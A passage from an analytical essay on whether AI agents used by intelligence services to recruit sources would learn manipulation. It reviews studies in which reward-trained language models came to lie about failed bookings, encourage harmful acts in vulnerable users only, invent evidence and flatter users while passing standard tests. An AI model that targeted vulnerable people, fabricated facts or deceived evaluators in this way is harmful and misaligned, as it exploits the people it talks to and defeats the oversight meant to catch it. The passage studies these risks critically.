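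This way of thinking gives sources little security. Petkus asks whether a service may abandon a source for the greater good, and describes a CIA memorandum from May 1963 about Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain and the United States and been caught by the Soviets. The memorandum called for the CIA to show concern for him, mainly because other people would be harder to recruit if the agency seemed to have abandoned him. That argument gives the agency no reason to look after a source whose fate will stay secret.

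Dudai (2023), in *Tinker, Tailor, Soldier, Informer*, argues that a policy of recruiting informers can do more harm than it is worth, even though each recruitment may be legitimate when considered alone. He accepts that informers have saved lives, but describes the combined harms of recruitment in conflicts such as those in Northern Ireland and the occupied Palestinian territories. Armed groups kill people they suspect of informing, including some who never did. Neighbours shun the families of exposed informers. Victims and witnesses stop reporting crimes because they fear the police will try to recruit them.

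### Just intelligence

Several writers have adapted the rules of just war to spying. Bellaby (2011), in *What's the Harm?*, a doctoral thesis, proceeds in two steps. He first identifies the harm that a method does to people's vital interests, which include their bodily and mental integrity, autonomy, liberty, sense of self-worth and privacy. He then asks whether six principles justify that harm:

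- just cause
- legitimate authority
- right intention
- last resort
- proportionality
- discrimination between legitimate targets and everyone else

Bellaby arranges methods on a "ladder of escalation", on which more harmful methods need stronger justification. He classes deception, seduction and bribery as indirectly coercive, and discusses blackmail together with torture as directly coercive. David Omand, who once ran the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Mark Phythian, a professor of politics, also apply just-war principles to intelligence in *Principled Spying*.

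The coming invasion gives the service a just cause in all four cases, so much depends on the last-resort condition. In case A, the service could send the same honest letter three months later, unless the invasion might come sooner. In cases B and D, it would need good grounds for thinking that an open approach would fail. Case C is already an open approach, so the remaining question is whether the warning is worth the danger to the parent.

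The main objection to this framework is that spying isn't war. Bellaby, in *Intelligence and the just war tradition*, acknowledges that much spying is closer to police work. Scherf adds that the criteria become circular. A service is supposed to spy only on legitimate targets, but it often has to spy on people to find out who those targets are. It would have to pry into the widower's life before it could know that he had heard about the invasion. The last-resort criterion has a similar problem, because services collect information all the time, long before there is a threat to respond to.

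Scherf also thinks just intelligence theory is more useful to the people who authorise operations than to the officers who carry them out, although the officers decide what to say to a source. An AI agent would widen this gap, since a senior official could approve an operation on all six criteria without anyone judging whether a particular message was fair.

### Fabre's account

The philosopher Cécile Fabre finds the just-war framework less useful. In her 2022 book, *Spying Through a Glass Darkly*, she argues that espionage is justified only to prevent violations of fundamental rights, meaning rights to the freedoms and resources people need to flourish. It must also be necessary, proportionate and likely to work. If the service in the test cases were planning an invasion of its own, or wanted an advantage in trade talks, Fabre would reject all four approaches, including the honest offer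 to the parent.

She allows a great deal when the cause is just. Parry's review of *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* explains her reasoning. People can lose their usual right not to bear a burden if they are responsible for an unjust threat or have a duty to help others in need. Anyone who holds secrets that would stop a serious violation of rights has a duty to pass them on, unless the burden on them would be too great. People who share responsibility for the violation have to bear greater burdens. So all four officials may have a duty to reveal the invasion plan, in which case the service would be pressing them to do what they ought to do anyway.

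Fabre applies this reasoning even to blackmail. In one of her examples, a service threatens to expose an official's affair with a man in a country where homosexuality is a crime. She thinks the threat may be permissible if it makes him do his duty, but carrying it out may not be. Dudai replies that it makes little sense for a service to make such threats often and never carry them out. He adds that once a community knows about the practice, it suspects all its gay members of informing. If Fabre allows that threat, she would presumably allow the milder pressure in case A, provided nothing gentler would produce the warning in time.

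She holds that no benefit could justify sexual deception. If the service sends its own man to seduce the official under a false identity, then in her view the official has not validly consented to sex and the seducer has raped him. Parry has doubts. In his variation, the service emails the official discounts for a gay bar where it has hidden cameras, and the official has sex with a man who knows nothing about the operation. That man hasn't deceived the official and doesn't seem to have raped him, so if the service has wronged the official sexually, the wrong needs another explanation. Parry also finds it hard to believe that Zheng Pingru acted wrongly. Zheng, a Chinese socialite, began a sexual relationship with a senior officer in a brutal secret police force that collaborated with the Japanese occupiers, so that she could gather information and help to assassinate him.

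The dispute matters for case B because software has no body, so a romance conducted entirely by message might never involve sex. Fabre's absolute ban would then not apply, and the feigned love would be one more deception to weigh against the invasion. A service that wants to forbid its agent from feigning love needs a reason that doesn't depend on sex. One possible reason is that the agent would be inducing someone to risk prison for a person who does not exist.

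Gartin (2023), reviewing *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* in the CIA's journal, notes that Fabre's theory also includes the demanding claim that we owe protection to all human beings, not only to our own side. The source's rights therefore count as much as those of the people the warning would save. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Fabre thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that much of what intelligence agencies do is wrong by her standard. The reviewer worries that governments will stretch the theory, because they often invoke "national security" to protect things that have nothing to do with fundamental rights.

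### The verdicts compared

The table applies each view to the four cases, on the assumption that the invasion is real and the service wants to prevent harm to civilians.

| May the service do this? | A: grief | B: feigned love | C: treatment for a child | D: false flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCSP's principles | No | No | Yes, if the parent understands the risk and the service keeps its promise | Unclear: SCSP contradicts itself |
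| Kantian | No | No | Disputed | No |
| Consequentialist | Yes, if the benefits outweigh all the harm | Yes, on the same condition | Probably | Yes, on the same condition |
| Just intelligence | Only if it can't wait | Only if nothing gentler would work | Yes, if proportionate | Only if an open approach would fail |
| Fabre | Yes, if necessary and proportionate | The same, but never if it involves sexual deception | Yes, if necessary and proportionate | Yes, if necessary and proportionate |

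The top two rows contain most of the unconditional prohibitions. The other three contain conditions, and somebody has to judge whether the facts meet them, such as whether an invasion is really coming or whether an honest letter would have worked. An AI agent that made these judgments itself would be deciding when its own prohibitions stop applying.

Fabre (2023) writes in *Reply to Critics* that forbidding human officers from using sexual blackmail is easy. Judging whether a potential informer grasps the risks and what the work may do to his family is much harder, and requires practical wisdom. So even a service that accepted Fabre's theory could reasonably give its AI agent flat prohibitions on cases A, B and D, and require a person to decide on any exception.

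### Whether a trade built on lying can forbid manipulation

Some practitioners would find this exercise naive. An officer who lies about her name, her job and her reasons for being friendly is already manipulating people by most of the definitions in the previous section. If she may do that, it seems arbitrary to object when she mentions a dead wife. Petkus reports that some people similarly see false flags as no different from ordinary recruitment, because both involve manipulation.

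The objection succeeds against a ban on all manipulation, which would end undercover recruitment, but not against a narrower ban. Boxing consists of hitting people, yet it can coherently ban punches below the belt. A narrower ban still needs a principled place to draw the line.

Under the framework SCSP suggests, an ethical service may obscure some information from the people it wants to recruit, but it generally makes sure that they understand the risks and are willing and able to bear them. On this view, officers may hide who they are, but they may not hide the danger or exploit a weakness that stops the person from judging it. For example, a source can decide whether to risk prison without knowing his officer's real name, but not without knowing that prison is a risk.

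Scherf recounts an operation that shows why the distinction matters. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a CIA officer, paid a source for secrets and assured him of safe passage abroad, knowing that the CIA would leave him behind. Days later the source was dead. The fatal lie was the promise of safe passage, whatever the officer had told him about his own name or job.

The distinction is harder to maintain when the source's risk depends on the officer's identity. A researcher who thinks she is writing market reports for a consultancy in Hong Kong doesn't know that a court could convict her of espionage. A false employer can hide nearly all of this danger from her, though a false name alone would hide very little. Petkus describes another harm of false flags. A source who believes he is helping Israel may be helping one of its enemies, so his information harms the people he wanted to protect.

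The target can be in danger before the service asks for anything dangerous, so correcting these lies just before that request may be too late. Petkus lists this danger among the problems of the assessment stage, since the target's own counterintelligence officers may notice the attention. If investigators found that ALMOND, the researcher in SCSP's story, had offered a stranger a secure channel, they might not believe that ALMOND had no idea who the stranger was. If consent to risk is the standard, the service has to reveal itself before the first step that could get the person into trouble, when it may not yet have won any trust.

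It is also hard to say what counts as a weakness. People who spy for money want money, but there is nothing wrong with their judgement. Appeals to ego are more troubling, and Petkus wonders whether it is fair to flatter people whose need for praise comes from a traumatic upbringing. His example is Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow. A psychiatrist who interviewed Hanssen said that his father's treatment of him was "borderline abusive". Petkus observes that a recruiter could turn resentment of such a father into resentment of an employer.

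Petkus's own standard for mental illness is largely practical. He rules out people with severe disorders because they couldn't function as sources, while suggesting that some people with milder ones might make suitable recruits. A better test would be whether the condition makes the person less able to weigh the risk. Recent grief often does, unlike a wish to send one's children to a good school, which may be just as strong a motive.

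Intelligence services can coherently forbid some manipulation even though their work depends on lying. But a service that took a source's consent to risk seriously would have to give up false flags and many false employers, which SCSP does not ask it to do.

### Whether deception by AI is different in kind

SCSP believes that AI makes deception different "in kind, not just degree" because an AI lacks empathy and remorse. Its example is feigned love. The scale of automated deception might also support the claim, as might the harm to sources who later discover they had been confiding in a machine.

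Empathy and remorse have not stopped human officers from telling the same lies. Markus Wolf, the East German spymaster, sent men to seduce lonely government secretaries in West Germany, and the men's capacity for remorse did not help the women they deceived. Mowatt-Larssen sacrificed a source, though he was troubled enough to ask himself whether he was any better than the man he had sacrificed. Empathy may well make officers cross the line less often, but that is only a difference of degree.

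SCSP's example is also hard to reconcile with its ambitions for the technology. In an earlier chapter, it describes software that detects a target's mood and simulates warmth, so that the target may come to see it as "a particularly understanding friend or ally", and calls this "a powerful asset in recruitment". If the software feels nothing, its sympathy is as false as its love would be. A person may risk more for a lover than for a friend, but this is again a difference of degree.

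A better argument for SCSP's view is that a friendship that begins as a cover can become partly real. Petkus believes that Penkovsky's British and American officers felt genuine pain when the Soviets captured and executed him. If software has no feelings, someone who confides in it can never have that kind of relationship with it. This distinguishes software from officers who come to care about their sources, but not from a seducer who feels nothing for his target.

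Fabre is sceptical of deep moral differences between human and technical spying, and Parry quotes her conclusion that there seems to be none "between eyes and lenses or between ears and bugs". But she is comparing ways of watching and listening, and recruiting a source can also involve feigning friendship. She also argues that automated surveillance doesn't violate privacy until a human looks at the data. That argument would not excuse a manipulative AI agent, because manipulation changes what a person believes or does even if no officer reads the messages.

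The argument from scale is stronger. Dudai writes that differences of quantity can lead to "qualitatively different phenomena", and his best example is the duty of care. Britain smuggled one valuable source, the KGB officer Oleg Gordievsky, out of the Soviet Union and gave him citizenship. Israel, according to Dudai, has not adequately protected the thousands of Palestinians at risk as suspected collaborators. A service that can keep a promise of rescue to one source may be unable to keep it to a thousand.

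Human recruiters caused all the harm Dudai describes, so mass recruitment isn't unique to AI. Many of his examples come from places where a state controls the population and can pressure almost anyone. A service writing to foreign officials doesn't have that power. Fabre accepts that mass recruitment can't be justified if it does as much harm as Dudai says, though she points out that recruiting fewer people may lead to more deaths in the short term. AI makes mass recruitment cheaper, and Fabre's critic Alex Leveringhaus argues that cheap spying technology tempts agencies into operations they would have hesitated over if they had needed to risk human sources. Copies of one model would also share its faults, so a callous habit could appear in every conversation and harm far more people than one callous officer handles.

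Whether or not this counts as a difference in kind, the duty of care suggests that a service should not let an agent cultivate more people than the service could protect if they were exposed. A service that can rescue 20 sources should not put 500 people at risk, even if the software could easily talk to all of them.

Finally, SCSP expects immense psychological harm if people learn that they risked their lives because of conversations with a machine, but it cites no evidence that this would hurt more than learning that a person had deceived them. Betrayal by people can also do lasting damage. Dudai quotes a former IRA member who found out that comrades he had stayed with, and perhaps gone on holiday with, had been informers, and who said that the personal betrayal "keeps the wound open". Some people might find it more humiliating to have confided in software, while others might mind less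 because no friend had lied to them.

Unlike the lack of empathy, the cause of this harm is something the service can change. The service could tell people, before they take any risk, that software wrote the messages. Nobody in SCSP's story tells ALMOND that the fellow specialist on the message board was a program. If ALMOND would have walked away on learning this, the service hid something that mattered to the decision.

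## Why an agent rewarded for recruiting may learn to manipulate

MARA hides from ALMOND that it is a program because its designers wanted it to. SCSP warns about manipulation that nobody designed, which an agent learns because it leads to recruitments. This can happen only if the agent selects whatever raises its objective and the objective doesn't count the wrong done to the person. These are the first and third premises of the warning, and researchers have tested both by training models to win people over and then checking how the models did it.

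### How reward makes a tactic more common

Reward training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, so nobody has to suggest a tactic, or even know that the model is using it.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can work. Suppose a recruiting agent brings up the target's bereavement in 5 per cent of its conversations, simply because its wording varies. Of those conversations, 20 per cent succeed, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The developers keep the successful conversations, discard the rest, and train the model to imitate what they kept. If *p* is the share of conversations that use the tactic, *s₁* the success rate with it and *s₀* the success rate without it, the share after one round of training is:

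*p′* = *p s₁* / (*p s₁* + (1 − *p*) *s₀*)

The first round raises the share from 5 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Because the tactic succeeds twice as often, every round doubles the odds that the agent will use it. After five rounds it appears in 63 per cent of conversations, and after ten in 98 per cent. Real training is noisier, and many algorithms limit how much the model can change at each step. But the tactic can spread without any person or program deciding to exploit grief.

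Under the formula, the tactic does not spread if the agent never mentions bereavement, because *p* starts at zero and stays there. Its share also does not grow if mentioning bereavement works no better than anything else. The formula does not include the wrong done to the target, so a cruel tactic does as well as a kind one with the same success rate.

An agent can learn to use a tactic that fails with most people if it can identify those it works on. Suppose the appeal to grief succeeds with 20 per cent of vulnerable people, who make up 2 per cent of the population, but with only 5 per cent of everyone else, while honest argument succeeds with 10 per cent of both groups. An agent that couldn't tell the groups apart would succeed only 5.3 per cent of the time with the tactic, so training would eliminate it. An agent that could tell them apart would learn to use the tactic on vulnerable people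 and avoid it with everyone else. In SCSP's design, the profiling stage would supply the information the agent needs to tell them apart.

### Learning to pick out susceptible users

In early evidence from games, Alexander Pan and colleagues published the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023, with 134 text adventures in which an agent chooses what a character does next. They used language models to label the scenes for deception, harm to others and attempts to gain power. They found some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically, but they could also steer agents towards less harmful choices. However, the agents deceived only fictional characters and were not trying to win their approval.

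*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied a situation closer to recruitment, in which a chatbot was rewarded for pleasing the person it was talking to. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and placed it in four kinds of conversation: therapy-like talks, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

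Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the reservation software failed, and users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted this. It learned instead to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.

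In these experiments, every user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. So Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Background notes implied that some users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others could make their own decisions. Only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that group made up 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the notes did not describe the susceptible users as gullible, which suggests that deleting such words from a target's profile would offer little protection.

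Each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply, whereas cultivating a source takes weeks or months. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps, but this was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a rewarded agent can learn whom to manipulate, but does not show that an agent can learn to manipulate someone over weeks or months.

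### Why the average looks harmless

Suppose an agent talks to 10,000 people, of whom 200 are vulnerable, and manipulates 90 per cent of them and none of the others. That is 180 people, or 1.8 per cent of the total. A service that tested the agent on a cross-section of users might well consider that rate acceptable. An agent that manipulated 3 per cent of people at random would do worse on the same test, even though a vulnerable person would face one-thirtieth of the risk.

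A small test could miss the problem. If the service tested the agent on 100 randomly chosen people, there would be about a 16 per cent chance that it manipulated none of them. If the service tested it only on its own staff, and none of them was vulnerable in the relevant way, they would find no manipulation however many conversations they held.

Once in use, the agent would also talk to an unrepresentative group, because MARA looks for people who seem frustrated or withdrawn. If it picked 400 of the 10,000 people, including 150 of the vulnerable ones, the agent would manipulate 135 of those 400, or about one in three.

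Reporting the rate for each group separately would reveal the problem, since the figures would be 90 per cent and zero. But the testers would first have to know which trait the agent was responding to, and reward training doesn't identify it. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the chatbot that had learned to target 2 per cent of users scored no worse than the original model.

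OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related problem with real users in April of that year, although it mentions no sign that the model singled anyone out. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "slightly" off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI thinks the user ratings probably contributed, but it had made several changes at once and could not isolate their effects.

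### Training models to win sales, votes and convictions

Williams and colleagues rewarded their chatbot for approval. A recruiting agent would be rewarded for changing what someone does, which is closer to selling or campaigning. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Each model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. One training method had the model imitate the version most of them chose, much as in the calculation above. The other also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

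The models became more persuasive and, in most cases, less honest, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media, reflects a rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent in the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or about three more in every thousand, while its social media disinformation fell.

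The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. They had first used short biographies. When they used age, income and other demographic facts instead, misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still increased, but on average election disinformation stayed level and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. These experiments show that rewarding success can make a model less honest, but the effect was usually small and did not appear in every case.

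Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect. Their models prosecuted cases from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, dating from 1674 to 1913. In each case the model had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Its reward was:

*r* = *μ₃* − *μ₀* + 0.1 *r_f*

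Here *μ₀* is the probability of guilt the juror assigns at the start, *μ₃* is the probability after the third turn, and *r_f* is a score for correct formatting. The prosecutor had instructions to be honest about the evidence, but the reward contained no term for honesty.

The smaller of the two main models raised a stubborn juror's estimate of the probability of guilt, which began at 10 per cent, by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 points afterwards. Over the 100 training steps, the facts it invented rose from about one per trial to more than six. When it prosecuted two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag, it cited surveillance video from a pub, although no trial in the records took place after 1913. The fabrication carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which were not part of the training.

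The model invented facts in 73 per cent of trials after training with a neutral juror, and in nearly all of them after training with a stubborn one. Training an agent to recruit officials who have never considered betraying their country could have a similar effect, because few people are harder to persuade.

But the experiment made lying unusually safe. The researchers told the simulated juror that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was "always true", whereas a real juror could ask to see the video. ALMOND falls between these two cases, because a researcher can check a technical claim made on a message board but can't easily check who is making it. An agent rewarded for recruiting ALMOND would have more to gain from lying about its identity than from lying about science.

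Wei and colleagues also counted uses of 11 "misaligned" tactics, but their categories don't match the definitions of manipulation discussed earlier. Telling the juror that guilt is over 90 per cent likely counts as "belief coercion", though it is close to what prosecutors normally do, while appeals to feelings of guilt and fear count as legitimate. The number of invented facts is therefore the most useful result, and the experiment gives little evidence about whether reward would teach an agent to exploit someone's grief.

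Two studies support the earlier suspicion that a trained agent acts on habit and may never calculate the best route to a recruitment. Wei and colleagues showed their models the evidence list and asked whether claims the models had invented were true. The models became worse at recognising the inventions as training continued, so at least some of the false claims were mistakes that reward had made more frequent. When Williams and colleagues had their chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. The first premise can therefore hold without any plan to manipulate, and an inspector who looked for one in the agent's reasoning might not find it.

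Reward can also favour honest tactics. When Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 trials, logical arguments were among the tactics most strongly associated with conviction, along with misrepresentation and invented evidence. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), which supplied their trial records, describes models that trained against jurors with varied ways of weighing evidence. Its case studies suggest that those models improved by emphasising causal links, anticipating counterarguments and handling weak evidence more carefully. Whether an agent rewarded for persuasion learns to manipulate depends on which tactics it happens to try and which ones work on the people, real or simulated, it trains with.

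### What a recruitment score would leave out

The third premise can easily hold by accident. A service can readily record whether someone agreed to become a source, but recording whether the agent wronged that person is much harder, partly because people who have been manipulated often don't know it and so don't complain. The score will therefore omit the wrong unless someone deliberately measures it.

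SCSP would also record whether each source proved productive, but there would be too few sources to train on. Williams and colleagues generated 76,800 opening situations for the therapy conversations alone, and no intelligence service recruits that many people. A service would have to train its agent on simulated targets or reward it for something more frequent than recruitment, such as getting a reply. With simulated targets, the agent would learn whatever worked on the simulation. Rewarding replies would give it a reason to make people dependent on the conversation, whether or not they became sources.

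*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that Meta developed to keep people engaged with the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team predicted signals such as whether a user would answer within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but concluded that a model could exploit these signals too easily for them to be used as a direct reward. For example, users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained on thumbs-ups would learn to flatter. The team instead relied mainly on the judgements of trained annotators, and used the signals only to help choose examples for the model to imitate.

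A service could similarly rely on its officers to rate the agent, as SCSP proposes. This would help if officers marked the agent down for treating people badly, but they can only penalise what they notice. The users in the booking experiment rewarded lies because they couldn't see that the booking had failed. An officer who reads a transcript sees more than the target does, but might not realise that the agent had timed a friendly message to follow a funeral. Officers under pressure to recruit might also give high ratings to conversations that produced recruits.

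The third premise therefore holds by default, but a service could try to make it false. Wei and colleagues tried this by subtracting points for forbidden tactics, which reduced the use of those tactics but also somewhat reduced persuasiveness.

### Simulated people, AI judges and small models

Most of these experiments used language models to play the people being persuaded. A model told to act as a gullible patient may reward things that no real patient would. Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small minority of real users to give such feedback. That is a reasonable answer for a chatbot with millions of users, but a service can't use it to estimate how many foreign officials are susceptible, or to what. El and Zou's results changed when they described their audience differently, which is another reason not to apply the percentages to real people.

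Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 56,283 political conversations between British adults and GPT-4o and used them to train a second model to predict which replies would change someone's opinion. Then, at each turn of new conversations, they had a chatbot draft at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With two open Llama models, this made the conversations more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

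The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. Their explanation is that persuasive replies tended to contain more factual claims, and the methods that increased the number of claims also tended to make them less accurate. Selection can therefore spread a harmful habit that doesn't contribute to success if it accompanies one that does. A service couldn't assume that its agent would avoid a cruel tactic just because the tactic didn't work. Still, the two-point fall in accuracy is modest, and an inaccurate claim is not necessarily manipulative.

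Using AI judges to detect misconduct is a smaller problem. Doctoral students who checked 30 of Wei and colleagues' transcripts agreed with 95 per cent of the judge's verdicts. El and Zou's checks on 100 examples also mostly supported their judge, though it was less reliable at spotting encouragement of unsafe behaviour. But these checks only establish what the models wrote, not whether manipulative messages change what real people believe and do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* and other experiments discussed in the next section address that question.

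The models in the training experiments were also small, and the leading models are far more capable. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in models with up to 27 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and Wei and colleagues found it in one with 14 billion. Greater capability might help an agent find honest arguments that work, but it might equally help the agent identify vulnerable people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that choosing the best of several draft replies made less difference to how persuasive models from leading developers were, possibly because their drafts were more alike. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that a large commercial model can still learn bad behaviour from user feedback. But none of these teams trained a leading model to persuade people and then measured how often it manipulated them.

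### Agents that are only told to recruit

A service might instruct an existing model to recruit someone without training it on results. The process described above would then not occur, and whether SCSP's warning applied would depend on how the model already behaved.

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026), thirteen leading models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. They were instructed to run the business profitably, and the instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited deception. The researchers examined 2,583 emails between the agents and found that 12.6 per cent contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. False claims were the most common, and the researchers could check many of them against the simulator's records. The odds that an email contained any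 of the four were 1.58 times as high when the agent sending it was low on stock. More profitable models were neither more nor less likely to send such emails.

So an agent can behave badly without any reward for recruiting, and may do so more often when it is struggling. But the recipients were other AI agents, and about seven in eight emails were acceptable. An instruction to be honest might have raised that share. The models' developers had also trained them with rewards, which may have left them with some of these habits.

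*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, a June 2026 study of leading models, found that their tendency to manipulate varies with the situation, so it would be a mistake to apply the 12.6 per cent figure to recruitment. When the manipulation involved misrepresenting what the model would do, it depended mainly on the rewards for manipulating and how readily the user tolerated it. A model that behaved well as a shop assistant might therefore behave badly as a recruiter, and a service would have to test it on recruitment.

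A service could end up rewarding manipulation even without training its agent. Hackenburg and colleagues made their chatbots more persuasive by choosing among finished replies, without changing the chatbots. Officers would be making the same kind of selection if they kept the instructions that produced recruits and discarded the rest. An agent would be too if it stored notes on which approaches had worked and consulted them before its next conversation. If the service looked only at the number of recruits, either process could spread manipulative methods.

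## Whether manipulation works better than honest argument

The second premise of SCSP's warning is that manipulative methods bring in more recruits than honest ones. Selecting for recruits spreads manipulative methods only if this is true.

An ideal test would give two copies of a model the same goal, let one manipulate people, limit the other to honest argument, and compare how many people each persuaded. Most experiments have compared an AI with a human persuader, with written material, or with an AI that had a different goal, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether manipulation works better than honest argument.

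### Whether manipulative tactics add anything

Google DeepMind tested manipulation in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, personal finance and health in each country (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and then learned more about the topic in one of three ways. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had been told to use manipulative cues to pursue a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose a policy. Others talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but had not been told to manipulate, and had been told not to deceive anyone or invent information. The rest turned over cards with one-sided statements on them.

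The researchers chose eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Afterwards, the researchers measured whether people had strengthened a view they already leaned towards or had switched sides, and asked them to make commitments. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and give up part of a bonus (three dollars in the US) to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see an adviser and stake a bonus on the investments they had chosen. In the health experiments, they could ask to see an adviser and trade their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, which participants learned only at the end.

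A language model searched the policy conversations for manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of Gemini's replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when Gemini was given only the hidden goal. Replies with cues were therefore more than three times as common when Gemini was told to manipulate, but its effect on people's beliefs and actions rose much less.

| Compared with reading cards | Policy | Finance | Health |
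|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their view | Both versions did better | Both did better, and orders to manipulate did best | The hidden goal alone did worse |
| Switched sides | Both did better | Both did better | Only orders to manipulate did better |
| Petition or adviser | Both did better | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gave up or staked money | No clear difference | Both did better | No clear difference |

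More manipulation did not usually lead to more influence. Ordering the AI to manipulate people was clearly more effective than giving it only a hidden goal on just two of these twelve measures, one in finance and one in health.

This doesn't show that honest argument works as well, because the experiment compared more manipulation with less. The restrained version still hid its goal, which makes it manipulative on Susser and colleagues' account, and it still used some of the cues. If cues fell at random among its replies, about 37 per cent of its five-reply conversations would contain at least one, against 84 per cent for the version told to manipulate. The eight cues also leave out flattery, feigned affection and the use of someone's grief, the tactics SCSP's warning is mostly about.

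Results for people in India also differed from those for people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a service could not assume that an agent it had tested at home would affect foreign officials the same way.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that extra tactics added little. In the study, 233 people asked GPT-4o for advice on imaginary dilemmas, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones. One version of the model tried to help. Another had the hidden goal of steering people to a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of established psychological tactics.

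In the emotional dilemmas, people moved to a harmful option in 12.8 per cent of cases with the helpful version, 42.3 per cent with the hidden goal, and 41.5 per cent with the hidden goal and the list. In the financial dilemmas, they did so in about 60 per cent of cases with either manipulative version, compared with 28 or 36 per cent with the helpful one (the paper gives both figures). The list may have made people more suspicious. In the financial dilemmas, 28.9 per cent of people who dealt with the version that had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 per cent for the hidden goal alone.

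But the version without the list was hardly honest. Its instructions were to consider each user's vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy, and GPT-4o had presumably learned many manipulative tactics from its training data. The only version that didn't manipulate people was also trying to get them to choose something different. The experiment shows that a model with a hidden goal can lead people into bad choices, but not whether it could have done so honestly.

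### Which tactics work

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people changed more in conversations that contained a particular cue. People changed less when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned others or sowed doubt about people's surroundings. These correlations don't establish that the cues caused the differences, because the researchers randomly assigned Gemini's instructions but not the cues it used, which it produced in response to each person. Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, so guilt would be associated with less change even if it helped a little. It may likewise have maligned others mainly when someone was already changing their mind.

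Some of these correlations may also be due to chance, because the researchers tested many and did not correct for that. They had already revised the results once after finding an error in how they filtered the data. To learn what effect guilt has, they would have to randomly assign who is exposed to it.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when people say goodbye to a companion chatbot. They sent 1,200 goodbyes to popular companion apps, and 37 per cent of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as making them feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry rather than because they were enjoying themselves.

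This is good evidence that the second premise is true for an agent rewarded for getting replies. But the same tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. An agent rewarded for immediate replies would therefore learn to use these tactics, but it might learn to avoid them if it were rewarded for whether the person is still talking to it six months later.

### Why information persuades

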